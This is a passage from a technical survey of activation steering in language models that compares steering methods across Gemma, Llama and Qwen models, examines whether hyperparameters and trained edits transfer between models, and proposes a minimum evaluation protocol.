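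Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, also compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, repeating the search for a direction on each model. DIM removes the difference in means, and ACE does the same with an affine correction. CAA adds a difference in means taken from multiple-choice prompts. PCA and LAT add main directions of variation, and LAT does so at several layers.

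Entanglement, their measure of side effects, is the root mean square change in score on every dataset outside the target behaviour. Unlike SteerScope's composite, it counts unintended improvements as well as losses, and the two can't cancel each other out. The table shows the improvement in the target behaviour divided by entanglement, so higher is better.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
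|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

Success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. LAT has the best ratio of improvement to entanglement for bias on Gemma and Qwen but the worst on Llama. PCA is the best method against hallucination on Llama but makes hallucination worse on Gemma. A negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse, because entanglement is never negative, although Siu and colleagues describe it as entanglement exceeding the improvement. A high ratio can come from a weak edit with few side effects, as with LAT on bias.

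Side effects vary between models. The 2026 conference version of *SteeringSafety* reports that steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 21% to the right on one model and 19% to the left on another. Results were more consistent within a model family. LAT had the best ratio for bias on Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so testing on a small model can help an engineer choose a method for a larger one in the same family.

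Siu and colleagues also tried a gate that applied the edit only to selected prompts. For hallucination, the gate generally improved the target behaviour with only a small increase in entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the neutral prompts used to set its threshold. A gate therefore needs to be retested for each new behaviour, even on the same model.

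### Keeping the hyperparameters

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues used the same training settings on both Gemma models for most methods, but not all. On the 9B model, the learning rate was more than five times higher for LoRA (0.005 instead of 0.0009), twice as high for RePS, half as high for ReFT-r1 and a fifth as high for the linear probe. Because the rates moved in both directions, no simple rule based on model size would have predicted all these changes.

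SSV, a vector trained on text, used the same learning rate on both models, but its overall gain in English was 0.36 on the 2B model and only 0.06 on the 9B model. Layer 20 is also at a different relative depth in each model, so the learning rate may not be the cause, but the comparison shows that copied settings can fail even within a model family. Clark's default settings had a similar problem on larger models.

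Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each model. The best strength rose from 0.8 to 1.2 for the difference in means and fell from 4 to 2.5 for S-PSR. On the 9B model, PCA, LAT and the linear probe all did best at 5, the highest strength tried, so a wider search might have improved their scores.

### Carrying over the trained edit

Direct evidence for the third claim mostly concerns fixed vectors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps between models to transfer probes and steering vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models can steer the 8-billion-parameter version. It attributes this to a similar arrangement of the vectors that the models use to score output tokens.

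*VERS* provides the most detailed test. It ran the same text through a small and a large Qwen3 model, fitted a linear map between their activations, and used the map to transfer the direction that shortens reasoning. It tuned the strength α for each model. The table gives results on 400 mathematics questions, with the accuracy change on 128 harder competition problems in the last column.

| Model | α | Output saved | Accuracy change | Change on hard problems |
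|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction transferred well between models. Random directions passed through the same maps made the output longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. On the 8B model, a simpler difference-in-means direction from the small model saved 22.0%, compared with 26.7% for one built in the 8B model itself, so the transfer lost about a sixth of the effect. All the models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, which makes transfer easier.

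Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, transferred an edit whose displacement depends on the activation. They ran 1,030 general prompts through a donor and a recipient model and fitted a linear converter in each direction. If Δ(h) is the displacement the donor's edit gives to an activation h, the recipient uses

f(a) = a + B Δ(Ca),

where C converts the recipient's activation to the donor's space and B converts the displacement back. The donor's edit was affine, so this isn't a test of nonlinear steering.

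In one experiment, the donor's edit encouraged step-by-step reasoning. Transferring it raised accuracy on a multistep arithmetic task for every model tested, sometimes about as much as direct training did. But up to 28.8% of the responses didn't follow the required answer format, and a few models produced no useful text. Reasoning edits also transferred less well between models with different architectures.

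The small number of prompts may explain some of these failures. A converter fitted on 1,030 examples can preserve at most 1,030 independent directions, while activations in the larger models have up to 4,096 coordinates. The converter discards any part of an activation or displacement outside the directions it preserves. Fitting the converters on more text would reduce this loss.

The formula would also work with a nonlinear Δ, but a nonlinear edit is harder to transfer than a constant displacement v. Transferring v requires only the converter B, since Bv is the same for every input, while a nonlinear edit also requires C, and a small error in C can put an activation on the wrong side of a gate.

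Even with perfect converters, the edit may not preserve the norm of the recipient's activation. Suppose C doubles the first coordinate and B halves it. The recipient's activation (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (−1.2, 0.8) in the donor's space. Reflecting it with a normal along (1, 1) gives (−0.8, 1.2), a displacement of (0.4, 0.4). Converted back, the displacement is (0.2, 0.4), and the edited activation is (−0.4, 1.2). The reflection preserves the norm in the donor's space, but in the recipient's space the norm rises from 1 to 1.26. Rescaling the result could restore the norm, but HPR would then no longer make exactly the edit it learned.

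Some pairs of models may be unsuitable for transfer. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted linear maps from candidate models to a Llama model and tested whether they could match each mapped activation to its text among 4,096 options. Each candidate model's success rate was either at least 90% or at most 5%. The researchers then reused probes on a new model with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that a linear gate might carry over, but they did not transfer steering edits.

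Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly even to a closely related model trained for reasoning.

### A minimum test

The following protocol is small enough for one behaviour and two models.

1. Choose prompts similar to those the deployed model will receive, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* recommends. Keep a second test set from another source or language. With 400 prompts, the standard error of a yes-or-no score is at most 2.5 points.

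2. Compare the edit with the unedited model, a prompt, a fixed vector and LoRA. Try several wordings of the prompt and tune the vector's layer and strength, giving every method the same number of validation runs. If the new edit learns from text, include a fixed vector trained on the same text, so that the comparison isolates the form of the edit.

3. Test at least three strengths. At each one, measure the target behaviour, relevance, fluency, general knowledge and safety, including safety under adversarial prompts. Report these scores separately, and compare methods at strengths where they change the target behaviour equally.

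4. Retrain on five random subsets, each with about a sixth of the data. Tune the strength again, and include a control with shuffled labels. Report the mean gain together with its standard deviation.

5. Fix the edit and its strength, then run the second test set. Report the gains themselves as well as the share retained.

6. Retrain on a model from another family, first with the original hyperparameters and then after a new search. The gap between the two results shows how much of the success depends on tuning.

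7. To claim that the trained edit itself carries over, convert it without retraining. Compare it with a random edit sent through the same converters and with a tuned fixed vector built in the new model.
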